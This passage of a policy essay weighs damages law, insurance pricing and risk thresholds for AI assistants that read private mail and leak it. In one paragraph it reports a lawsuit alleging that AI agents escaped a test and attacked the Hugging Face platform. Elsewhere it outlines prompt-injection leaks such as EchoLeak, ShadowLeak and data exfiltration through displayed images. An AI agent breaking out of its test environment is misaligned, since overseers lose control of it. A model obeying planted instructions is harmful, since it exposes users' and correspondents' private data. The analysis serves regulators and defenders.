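There are also good reasons for caution. Some people would not know that a company had injured them until they received compensation, and others might create their own injuries. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 19 March 2026, a man had subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later for the data it held on him, and demanded at least €1,000 when it refused. The optician accused him of doing this systematically to collect compensation.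 The judgment confirms that loss of control over data can be damage even if nobody misuses the data. But claimants must prove that they actually suffered the damage and that their own conduct was not its main cause. Alleging fear is not enough, since a national court must check that the fear is well founded.

European lawyers still disagree about whether loss of control is damage or only causes it. Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, trace part of the dispute to wording, because some judgments use "cause" and others "constitute". The German Federal Court treated loss of control as damage in itself in November 2025, in a case about users of a music-streaming service whose data had appeared on the dark web. It asked what the damage would be if loss of control only caused it, since claimants need not show any further tangible consequence. Clyde & Co's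 *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) describes this judgment as lowering the threshold again.

The German court also held that an earlier theft of the same data doesn't rule out damage from a new one, though it may reduce the amount. But in March 2026, a German regional appeal court decided that there is no loss of control if the data were already public or nobody was realistically likely to misuse them (Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026)). The two rulings are compatible if a criminal's private copy does not make data public, but lawyers will argue about which data count as public.

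Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, proposes a two-step standard for proving fear and loss of control, meant to separate ordinary inconvenience from real harm without making compensation automatic. The standard would help courts decide who should be compensated, but not how much, and the amount matters more when a mailbox is leaked. If a court accepts loss of control as damage but awards €100 in every case, it values a telephone number and a therapist's letter equally.

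British courts have moved towards the European position. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, whose lawyers had suggested £750 each for loss of control. Panopticon's *GDPR compensation claims*, a lawyers' commentary, describes judges who doubted that minor claims were serious enough to compensate. *Farley v Paymaster* followed in August 2025, after a pension administrator posted the yearly statements of more than 750 police officers to out-of-date addresses. The High Court had let only 14 claims continue, because only those officers could plausibly show that someone had opened the envelope.

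The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that officers need not prove that anyone read their statements, and that there is no minimum level of seriousness for a claim. They do need a well-founded fear of misuse. The court left the High Court to examine the individual claims. A fear that would be far-fetched for most people may be reasonable for a police officer whose address and date of birth have gone to a stranger. The ruling matters for leaks by assistants because the recipient of a misdirected email will rarely admit to having read it.

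### How much care does a provider owe?

In most lawsuits over leaks, the provider's defence will be that it took reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Let *P* be the probability of an accident, *L* the loss if it happens, and *B* the burden, or cost, of preventing it. The owner is careless if it fails to take a precaution when:

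*B* < *P* × *L*

The right side is the expected loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, the court should compare its cost with the reduction in expected loss.

A judge who applies Hand's test can't say whether a provider was careless without putting a price on a leak. Suppose an assistant has ten million users and attackers cause 700 leaks a year, as in the earlier example, and a filter costing $500,000 a year would prevent 560 of them. If the average leak does $5,000 of harm, including harm to correspondents and rare disasters, the filter prevents $2.8 million of harm a year and the provider is careless not to install it. If the average is $465, the earlier estimate for ordinary criminal misuse, the filter prevents only about $260,000 of harm a year and the provider can reasonably leave it out.

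Providers may also decide against the filter when they should install it, because they don't expect to pay for all the harm. The next table shows how much the filter would save the provider in damages if the average harm is still $5,000.

| What victims recover | Yearly saving from the filter |
|---|---|
| Full compensation for every leak | $2,800,000 |
| $100 for every leak | $56,000 |
| $100, but only one leak in ten comes to light | $5,600 |
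| $100, one in ten comes to light, and victims can trace half of those to the assistant | $2,800 |

*All inputs are assumed. The filter costs $500,000 a year.*

In the last row, the provider pays an average of $5 for a leak that does $5,000 of harm. It would install the filter only if it had other reasons, such as the cost of investigating leaks, the fear of losing customers, or fines. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These pressures may well be stronger than the threat of damages, but few of them increase with the harm to victims.

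Economists' standard remedy for harm that often goes unpunished is to divide the harm by the chance that the injurer will have to pay. With a 5% chance, the award for a $5,000 harm would be $100,000. European courts can't do this under Article 82. According to Allnutt and Becker, the Court of Justice ruled in Quirin Privatbank that damages only compensate and do not punish or deter, so the degree of the company's fault can't affect the amount. Regulators would have to make up the difference through fines.

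Even when uniform awards match the average harm, they give the provider roughly the right incentive to reduce the number of leaks but almost none to protect the people who would suffer most. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 leaks do $500 of harm each, and the other ten, which affect at-risk users, do $500,000 each. The average is $5,495. A stricter setting that costs $1 million could prevent just those ten leaks, avoiding $5 million of harm. But if every victim receives $5,495, the setting saves the provider only about $55,000 in damages.

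### Negligence, strict liability and fixed damages

A provider pays under negligence only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Fixed damages set the amount in advance and can accompany either rule. In a hypothetical leak, 990 people lose $100 each and ten lose $100,000 each, for a total of $1,099,000, and every victim finds out and sues.

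| Rule | What the provider pays |
|---|---|
| Negligence, if the provider took reasonable care | $0 |
| Negligence, if it did not | $1,099,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,099,000 |
| A fixed $107 each, regardless of care | $107,000 |
| Actual loss or $107 each, whichever is higher, regardless of care | $1,105,930 |

A negligence rule encourages providers to take reasonable precautions, but a court has to decide how much care was reasonable, and that depends on the monetary value of the harm from a leak, which is disputed. A careful provider also pays nothing for the leaks that still occur, so it has little reason to ask whether the assistant needed access to the whole mailbox, unless a court is willing to treat broad permissions as carelessness.

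Strict liability makes the provider pay for every leak, so no one has to argue about whether it took enough care, and it has a reason to limit the assistant's permissions. One serious objection is that a company can't pay more than it owns, so it may ignore the risk of rare leaks large enough to bankrupt it. This supports compulsory insurance. The other is that a provider may withhold a useful assistant if it bears all of the harm while users get most of the benefit. This objection is weaker where the provider can charge users for a valuable feature.

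Fixed damages are most useful for small harms that are real but expensive to prove, such as an illness revealed in a calendar invitation. They can also be far too high. At $107 per person, damages for a flaw that briefly exposed one trivial fact about each of ten million users would exceed $1 billion. California sets a fixed minimum and fully compensates larger losses, which works better than a flat sum when a few people lose far more than the rest. But it covers only a short list of data types, which limits its usefulness for leaks from inboxes.

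### Dividing the bill

An attacker who steals data through an assistant ought to pay for the harm, but victims seldom find an attacker who can. The others who might pay are the user who connected the mailbox, the company that deployed the assistant, and the developer of the underlying model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues call this spread of responsibility the problem of "many hands". They argue that the European AI Act does not solve it, because the Act relies on companies giving one another information about their systems. Each company may know how its own part works but not how the parts behave together.

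Contracts usually shift the loss to the user. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, the losses that follow indirectly from a product's failure. Someone who writes to the user hasn't agreed to that disclaimer. But they can't easily claim against the user, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, which would normally include a private person organising their own mail. The GDPR does apply to the companies that provide the tools.

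The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. If an accounting firm connects an assistant to its staff's email, the firm is normally the controller and the assistant's provider is a processor. Under Article 82, each company involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage owes the victim the whole amount. A client who loses €50,000 can therefore recover all of it from the provider if the accounting firm is bankrupt and the provider was also at fault. The provider can then try to recover the firm's share. A developer that only published a model, which others run on their own computers, may not be involved in the processing.

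Economists would generally assign the loss to the party that can prevent the leak at the lowest cost. In EchoLeak, that was clearly Microsoft, because no setting available to customers would have stopped the attack. A company that lets its assistant email outsiders without approval, against the provider's advice, should bear more of the loss. The model developer's share is harder to determine. Its model may follow planted instructions, but the deploying company decided how much private mail to give it and whether it could send anything out.

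American states have begun to sue developers directly. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence and strict liability over harms linked to ChatGPT, including deaths (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). California sued on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. California's Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

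The theory matters for leaks because defendants often blame an unexpected event that came between their conduct and the harm. A developer can't blame its agent's behaviour in this way if that behaviour was foreseeable. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That response may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. Companies that publish success rates for prompt injection would have the same difficulty after a leak.

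No court has yet accepted California's theory in this case. The case concerns experimental models, not a released assistant. The state is also suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and is seeking court orders, penalties and the profits OpenAI made from the practices it is challenging. If the state wins, the case would change how OpenAI tests its models, but it would not set a dollar value on anyone's leaked data.

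### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The injured person doesn't have to be the buyer, so someone who corresponded with the assistant's user can claim. If a company builds an assistant around someone else's defective model, the model's developer can be liable as a component maker. Manufacturers remain responsible for later updates they control, and a hacker's involvement does not reduce their liability to the victim.

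Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, provided the claimant shows that either was likely. These rules would remove some of the main obstacles for victims of a leak, but the directive covers only certain kinds of damage.

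| What the assistant does | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if they can't recover them free of charge |
| Sends the photographs to a stranger | No, not by itself |
| Leaks therapy notes, and the patient develops a medically recognised depression | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Leaks therapy notes, and the patient is ashamed and frightened but not ill | No |
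| Leaks a bid, and the self-employed user loses the contract | No |

The directive provides compensation for destroyed or corrupted private data, but its introductory text expressly distinguishes this from data leaks, which it leaves to the GDPR. According to the same text, an invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss does not trigger liability on its own. Psychological injury counts only when it is medically recognised.

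The directive will therefore matter mainly for the most severe leaks. If exposure leads to a violent attack or a serious mental illness, the victim can use strict liability and the presumptions about proof. Other victims, including some with ruinous losses such as the end of a career, depend on the GDPR, under which the company can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible.

### Insurance for AI agents

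A provider or deploying company can pay an insurer to take on its liability. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most insurance for AI agents is "silent": older policies cover AI losses only because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers have therefore charged nothing for the risk. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported having mature rules for autonomous agents. Many of the paper's contributors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so they have an interest in a larger market.

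Insurers normally set premiums from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so claims data are soon out of date. They propose basing premiums on tests of the particular system instead, including simulated attacks. An insurer could, for example, charge less for an assistant that resists repeated prompt injections or asks for approval before sending anything out.

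Xu and colleagues go further and price each task separately, using the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did. Their premium has two parts:

premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

The insurer chooses *θ* to cover its costs and profit, and *λ* to pay for the capital it must hold against bad outcomes. With invented values of 0.2 for *θ* and 0.1 for *λ*, an expected loss of $100 and a worst-case average of $1,800 give a premium of $120 + $180, or $300. A policy limit keeps both parts of the premium finite even if the underlying losses have a tail exponent below one. Any loss above the limit stays with the company or the victims.

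In a simulated set of customers, pricing by task reduced the average error in premiums from about $17,700 to $569. With one price for everybody, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Xu and colleagues also tested controls that intervene before a risky action. On records of 1,000 real programming tasks, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Neither test involved private mail, and the simulated result depends on assumed losses, which are the hardest part to estimate for leaks.

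They conclude that an insurer can price coverage only for an agent with a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable tasks, not for a general-purpose one. An assistant that files travel receipts from one folder might qualify, but one that can read the whole mailbox and write to anybody probably would not.

Insurance premiums also reflect the low amounts that courts award. An insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so if a court would award €100 for a leak that did €5,000 of harm, the premium will be based on the €100. A low premium could therefore mean that an assistant is safe, or that people harmed by its leaks are unlikely to win much in court.

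Insurers also can't spread the risk of a flaw shared by many customers by adding more customers. Suppose that leaks cost an insurer $10 per customer in 99 years out of 100, but a flaw in a popular model raises this to $1,000 in the other year. The average is $19.90 per customer a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is at least $98.50 per customer, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. This kind of loss is plausible because more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues.

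Insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Trout and colleagues want insurers to write policies that cover AI agents explicitly, and they think coverage in the billions of dollars is possible by 2030. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. An accounting firm with such a policy would be covered if its own careless settings caused a leak, but not if a flaw in the model exposed its clients' mail along with that of thousands of other firms. For much larger disasters, they suggest a mutual fund owned by the AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support.

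## How safe should an assistant be before it may read people's messages?

A deployment threshold is the level of risk above which a company should not release an assistant or give it a particular permission, such as sending email. Setting one requires deciding how much harm is tolerable and estimating how much harm a leak does. If the tolerable harm averages $1 per user per year, then on the assumptions below, about 4 users in 10,000 could suffer a leak each year, or 5 in 100,000 if attackers seek out the people they can hurt most. No privacy law seems to include such a figure, and no developer seems to have published one.

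### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption. An assistant has 10 million users, and each user's inbox has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking per year, so 1,000 inboxes leak in an average year. Most victims lose a little time and money. Some suffer a serious fraud or lose an important client, and one victim in 1,000 suffers something far worse.

| Harm | Share of victims | Loss to each | Contribution to the average |
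|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 94% | $200 | $188 |
| Serious | 5.9% | $5,000 | $295 |
| Grave | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 |
| All | 100% | | $2,483 |

Grave harm might mean a ruined career and a forced move. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, as American transport regulators assume, $2 million also corresponds to about a 15% chance of dying. The average severity is $2,483, and about 80% of it comes from the worst-hit 0.1% of victims. The expected loss is:

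1/10,000 × $2,483 ≈ $0.25 per user per year

That is about $2.5 million a year across all users, but the total would vary widely from year to year. The chance that none of 1,000 leaks does grave harm is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

| Grave cases in the year | Share of years | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | about $0.5 million |
| One | 37% | about $2.5 million |
| Two | 18% | about $4.5 million |
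| Three or more | 8% | $6.5 million or more |

After a year with no grave case, even a provider that had traced every victim would estimate the average harm at about $480 and the expected loss at 5 cents per user, a fifth of the true figure. Researchers would have to follow about 3,000 victims without finding a grave case before they could conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.1% of victims suffer grave harm.

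### Targeted victims and shared flaws

So far the example assumes that leaks affect users at random. An attacker who can choose mailboxes would look for people with a lot to lose. If 1% of victims, instead of 0.1%, fall into the most severe group, the average severity rises to about $20,500 and the expected loss to about $2.05 per user, although the number of leaks is still 1,000. Tests of how often an assistant follows planted instructions would not detect this change, because the assistant is no easier to fool.

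Many inboxes can also leak at once. Suppose no inbox leaks in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that exposes a million users. The average is still 1,000 inboxes a year, and with the original mix of victims the expected loss is still $0.25 per user. But the event would cost about $2.5 billion and do grave harm to about 1,000 people. The provider would also have a 99% chance of going ten years without a leak, so its record would look much better than that of a competitor with 1,000 separate leaks every year.

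### From tolerable harm to a permitted leak rate

Once somebody has decided how much harm is tolerable, the rest is division:

permitted leak rate = tolerable harm per user per year ÷ average severity

If the tolerable harm is $1, the permitted rate is 1 ÷ 2,483, or about 4 in 10,000. If attackers target their victims, it is 1 ÷ 20,500, or about 5 in 100,000. The earlier example of attacks on users in general gave a rate of 7 in 100,000, which is well within the first limit but exceeds the second. A provider with that leak rate would need some idea of how attackers choose their victims to know whether its assistant was safe enough.

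Mistakes need a separate calculation. If a needless detail in a message to a colleague does $5 of harm on average, the same $1 per user per year would allow one such disclosure a year for every five users. A single limit on leaks would be far too strict for such disclosures or far too lax for stolen mailboxes. The combined harm from both would still have to stay within the $1.

The $1 is the least scientific part of the calculation. It could come from any of several rules for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the same assistant can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another.

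### Weighing benefits against expected harm

The most familiar rule is to release the assistant if its total expected benefit exceeds its total expected harm. If it saves each user $40 worth of work a year, as in the earlier example, the benefit is $400 million a year. The expected harm is $2.5 million, or $20.5 million with targeting. The assistant would pass easily, and would still pass until the leak rate reached about 1.6% a year, or 0.2% with targeting.

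This rule has advantages. It counts what people lose when a company withholds a useful product, including a blind user for whom the assistant may be worth thousands of dollars a year. It also allows a fair comparison with having no assistant, since mailboxes leak then too. People fall for fake login pages and send mail to the wrong address, and an assistant might catch some of these errors. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, points out that an AI agent can sometimes handle sensitive data that an employee would otherwise have to see. Strictly, then, the leak rate in the calculation should be the increase that the assistant causes.

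The rule requires putting a dollar value on harms that nobody can value well, but the margin here is wide enough that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer. A more serious objection is that the rule ignores who gains and who loses. Under the rule, $40 of convenience for each of 50,000 users offsets $2 million of harm to one person, even if that person gets nothing in return.

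### Limiting the worst years

A provider or regulator could instead cap the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1%. International banking regulators use this kind of measure for trading losses. The two versions of the worked example have the same expected loss but very different expected shortfalls.

| | 1,000 separate leaks a year | A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million leaks |
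|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Loss exceeded in only 1% of years | about $8.5 million | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | about $9.4 million | about $248 million |

*The worst 1% of years in the last column contains one year in ten with a loss of $2.5 billion, and no loss in the other nine.*

The middle row shows that a simple percentile is a poor guide, because the disaster happens in fewer than 1% of years and the percentile does not reflect it at all. A $100 million cap on expected shortfall would allow the first assistant and block the second until the provider had, for example, divided its users among separate systems so that one flaw could not expose them all.

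The case for such a cap is strongest when a disaster would exceed what anyone can repair. A company with $500 million can't compensate the victims of a $2.5 billion leak, and a million frightened people would overwhelm police and charities that might have helped 1,000. But a person whose life is ruined is no better off if a thousand others are ruined over a thousand years rather than on the same day. The cap also depends on the largest, rarest losses, which are the hardest to estimate because losses from breaches have heavy tails. A provider could probably defend any estimate between $10 million and $1 billion, which makes the rule easy to manipulate. Requiring the estimate would still be useful, because a provider would have to consider how many mailboxes a single flaw could open.

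### Limiting the risk to each person

A third approach caps the risk to any individual, whatever the benefit to others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does this for industrial hazards, and generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public.

The average user in the worked example has a 1-in-10-million yearly risk of grave harm, but no individual user faces that risk. Suppose that any leak would cause grave harm to 0.1% of users, or 10,000 at-risk people, and only minor or serious harm to everyone else. If leaks are random, each at-risk user has a 1-in-10,000 chance of grave harm per year. If attackers target at-risk users, and ten of the 1,000 victims come from this group, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for grave harm, the assistant would be just within the limit in the first case and at ten times the limit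 in the second.

A ceiling protects people whose losses an average would hide, without putting a price on those losses. But it can give strange results. If each of the 10 million users had a risk exactly at the ceiling, the assistant would pass even though it gravely harmed 1,000 people a year. Yet a single dissident with a 1-in-100 chance of exposure would block the release for everyone. A ceiling therefore works better for particular permissions or groups of users than for the release as a whole. The provider could then release the assistant, but would have to offer the dissident a safer version or advise against connecting the mailbox at all.

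### Refusing the trade

Some people would reject all of these sums because they think privacy is a right, and that convenience for many can't justify violating it for a few. In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Most people think the broadcast should stop, however many viewers there are. Similarly, millions of saved minutes arguably can't justify exposing a woman's hiding place.

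The technician, however, is certainly suffering, while each correspondent and user faces a small chance of harm. People accept a small risk of killing someone for a modest convenience whenever they drive to a restaurant. Refusing to accept any risk of a leak would rule out email itself.

The objection is stronger for harms that are certain. The AEPD distinguishes a risk from a "critical impact", an effect on people's rights that is sure to occur. Its example is recording all of a person's communications, which affects that person even if nothing leaks. The data controller has to show that such an effect is proportionate to the purpose, and can't discount it by a low probability. An assistant that processes every message in a mailbox has this kind of effect on everyone who wrote to the user. The expected-loss calculation values that effect at zero, because it counts harm only once data reach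 the wrong person.

### Should people who gain nothing count?

The worked example also leaves out harm to correspondents. If each leak does an average of $5 of harm to each of 500 correspondents, as in the earlier example, the average severity doubles to about $4,980, and a tolerance of $1 allows only about 2 leaks per 10,000 users. Leaving this harm out would be hard to justify, since correspondents did even less than users to cause it.

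Counting correspondents' losses in the total doesn't protect them much, because users' benefits still exceed everyone's losses. Economists sometimes defend such outcomes by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but correspondents aren't actually compensated. At the other extreme, a rule against making anyone worse off would forbid every assistant that reads incoming mail.

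One possible answer is that most people will use assistants themselves, so they will expose their friends to a risk and accept a similar one in return, as drivers do. This is fairly convincing for two colleagues with similar habits and secrets, but it fails for someone who uses no assistant and for an at-risk person who has much more to lose from a leak than the people she writes to.

The best solution for correspondents is probably a ceiling on individual risk as well as a test of total benefit, but the ceiling would be difficult to enforce. Suppose a woman in hiding has emailed her address to 20 people, and each of their inboxes has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking each year. The chance that at least one leaks in a year is about 1 in 500. If any leak would lead her former husband to her, her risk is 20 times the ceiling, even though every assistant meets it. No provider can see her total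 risk, so each would have to aim well below the ceiling for messages from people outside its service.

### What the law requires

The EU's GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it begins processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on that risk. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead. The risks to correspondents count too, because the GDPR protects everyone whose data an organisation processes.

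An assistant does not automatically require such an assessment. NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* summarises the British position that organisations must carry one out if they conclude that an AI agent will create a high risk. The AEPD regards agents as a new technology but likewise makes the duty depend on what the agent does. It adds that an organisation should review any earlier assessment when it introduces an agent. A firm with an approved assessment for its email system therefore can't rely on it without review after connecting an assistant.

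California's rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, explain that a business must assess the risk before it starts certain activities, including processing sensitive personal information. Californian law counts the contents of email and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, so the requirement should cover most assistants that read mail. If the processing began before 2026, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new feature that makes harm more likely.

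The assessment must weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits. Its goal, according to the final wording quoted by the National Law Review, is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. Colorado's rule, reproduced by the advertisers' association ANA (2024), is more demanding because the assessment must demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards. Both are versions of the net-benefit rule, and neither specifies how to measure risks and benefits in the same units.

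California's version has three weaknesses when applied to leaked inboxes. The first is that the statute, reproduced by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023), weighs benefits to the business, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against risks to the consumer alone. The law defines a consumer as a California resident, so it presumably covers a correspondent who lives in Sacramento but not one who lives in Oregon.

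The rules also direct attention away from the worst cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes reputational and psychological harms as possible effects on an "average consumer". In the worked example, a typical victim loses $200, and an assessment based on that loss would miss more than 90% of the harm.

Finally, outsiders may never see a business's reasoning. The business must identify the benefits and harms, but it no longer has to record either in the report that regulators can demand. The Agency dropped that requirement to simplify the rules for businesses. Francis and Gluck note that the yearly submissions, which begin on 1 April 2028, contain mostly counts of assessments and the kinds of data involved. A regulator could therefore learn that a company had assessed its assistant, what safeguards it chose and that it decided to proceed, without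 learning how harmful the company thought a leak would be.

The European AI Act adds little for now. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most of its substantive duties apply to systems classed as high-risk, and that AI agents often fall outside that class. Legislators have also postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Regulators' advice on agents

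Between November 2025 and March 2026, data-protection authorities for the EU institutions, Britain, Spain and Turkey published documents on AI agents, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. The report from Britain's ICO lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. But the ICO's *Next steps* describes the report as early thinking, not guidance, and a statutory code is still in preparation. The Dutch authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad system access can create serious risks (Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*).

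The Spanish document comes closest to setting a threshold for deployment. It adopts the "Rule of 2", which originated in browser security in 2021. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* lists the three risk factors as processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive data, and taking autonomous action. Without human oversight, an agent may combine at most two of them. The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email, which an organisation should not allow if anyone can write to it, it can read sensitive information without restriction, and it can send replies by itself.

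The rule leaves three ways to build an assistant:

| The assistant has | So it must not |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input and sensitive data | Act without human supervision |
| Sensitive data and automatic action | Take in material whose safety nobody has guaranteed |
| Untrusted input and automatic action | Have access to sensitive or personal data |

An assistant for an ordinary inbox can only use the first, since strangers can write to the inbox and the mail is private. This avoids the need to estimate a leak rate or put a monetary value on a secret, and it addresses the combination that made the documented attacks possible.

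How well the rule works depends largely on what counts as an action. In some attacks on Copilot, data leaked through an image that the assistant displayed in its answer, which few users would think of as sending a message. Requiring approval only before sending email would not have stopped these attacks. The rule also does little about misjudgments, because a user may approve a calendar invitation without noticing the word "hospital". The AEPD itself presents the rule as a minimum, focused on security. Its document doesn't cover household use, so it offers no direct guidance on private people who connect their own mailboxes.

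### What developers do before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties a model's most dangerous abilities to precautions. The 2025 versions set thresholds for risks such as help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but not for leaks of personal data. OpenAI's version focused on severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The shared flaw in the worked example would do grave harm to about 1,000 people and cost $2.5 billion, which is below both thresholds. It is reasonable to handle privacy outside these frameworks, which were designed for larger catastrophes, but developers don't seem to have published an equivalent threshold elsewhere.

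OpenAI instead puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that use the network because, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address their dangers. The company will remove a label once it decides that security has improved enough for general use, but it doesn't give a leak rate at which that would happen. The label leaves the decision to users, some of whom will accept the risk knowingly. Others may ignore the label because they are in a hurry, and the people who correspond with them don't see it.

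OpenAI's other measure is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts how data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI made it available to organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also switches off Deep Research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from displaying images in its answers. It would therefore have blocked ShadowLeak, which relied on Deep Research.

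OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that, even with the mode on, planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and that the company can't guarantee that no data will get out. Data may still leak through apps that an organisation leaves switched on. The page advises administrators against letting ChatGPT write to an app if a malicious outsider might see the result. It treats reading from a trusted app as less risky, although what the model reads could still be stolen by another route. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but means an impatient user can remove the protection.

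OpenAI first said the mode suited a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. That description fits people whom spies and business rivals might target. It does not obviously include a teenager who has at least as much to lose because his parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay.

### How safeguards change the sum

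A safeguard can reduce the number of leaks, the harm each one does, or the share that falls on at-risk users. The next table applies several safeguards to the version of the worked example in which attackers target at-risk users. All the effects are assumptions, since OpenAI does not say how much Lockdown Mode reduces leaks.

| Safeguard | Leaks per year | Grave cases per year | Expected loss per user |
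|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | $2.05 |
| Confirmation step that stops 80% of leaks | 200 | 2 | $0.41 |
| Access limits that keep half of the gravest secrets out of reach | 1,000 | 5 | $1.05 |
| Both of these | 200 | 1 | $0.21 |
| Strict mode that stops 90% of leaks, used by 5% of at-risk users | about 1,000 | 9.6 | $1.96 |
| The same mode, used by 90% of at-risk users | about 990 | 1.9 | $0.43 |

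The confirmation step relies on people reading what they approve. If habit or haste halves its effect, so that it stops only 40% of leaks, the expected loss is $1.23 and the assistant no longer meets a $1 limit. The AEPD's list of threats that agents create includes excessive trust in automated systems and shifting all responsibility onto human supervisors. Users who are asked for approval 50 times a day will probably give it every time. They are more likely to check a request if the assistant asks only when data would go to a new recipient.

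Access limits don't rely on anyone's attention at the moment of the attack. In an example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Limiting data by age can also help. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that providers could delete conversation histories automatically after three months. An assistant could also read only the last three months of mail unless its user asked for more, which would keep most of a twenty-year archive out of an attacker's reach while leaving the assistant almost as useful.

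The last two rows of the table differ only in how many at-risk users turn on the strict mode. If only 5% do, it hardly matters how good the mode is. A provider could raise that share by switching the mode on for everybody at the start and letting people relax it one permission at a time. Most users would then give up some convenience for very little benefit, since the expected loss to someone who is not at risk is about 5 cents a year.

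For an at-risk user facing targeted attacks, the expected loss is 1/1,000 × $2 million, or $2,000 a year, against a benefit of $40. Even a mode that stops 90% of leaks leaves an expected loss of $200, so this user would do better not to connect the mailbox. The assistant might meet the $1 limit for its users as a whole and still be a bad choice for 10,000 of them. A provider that knows this should tell people before they connect their mail.
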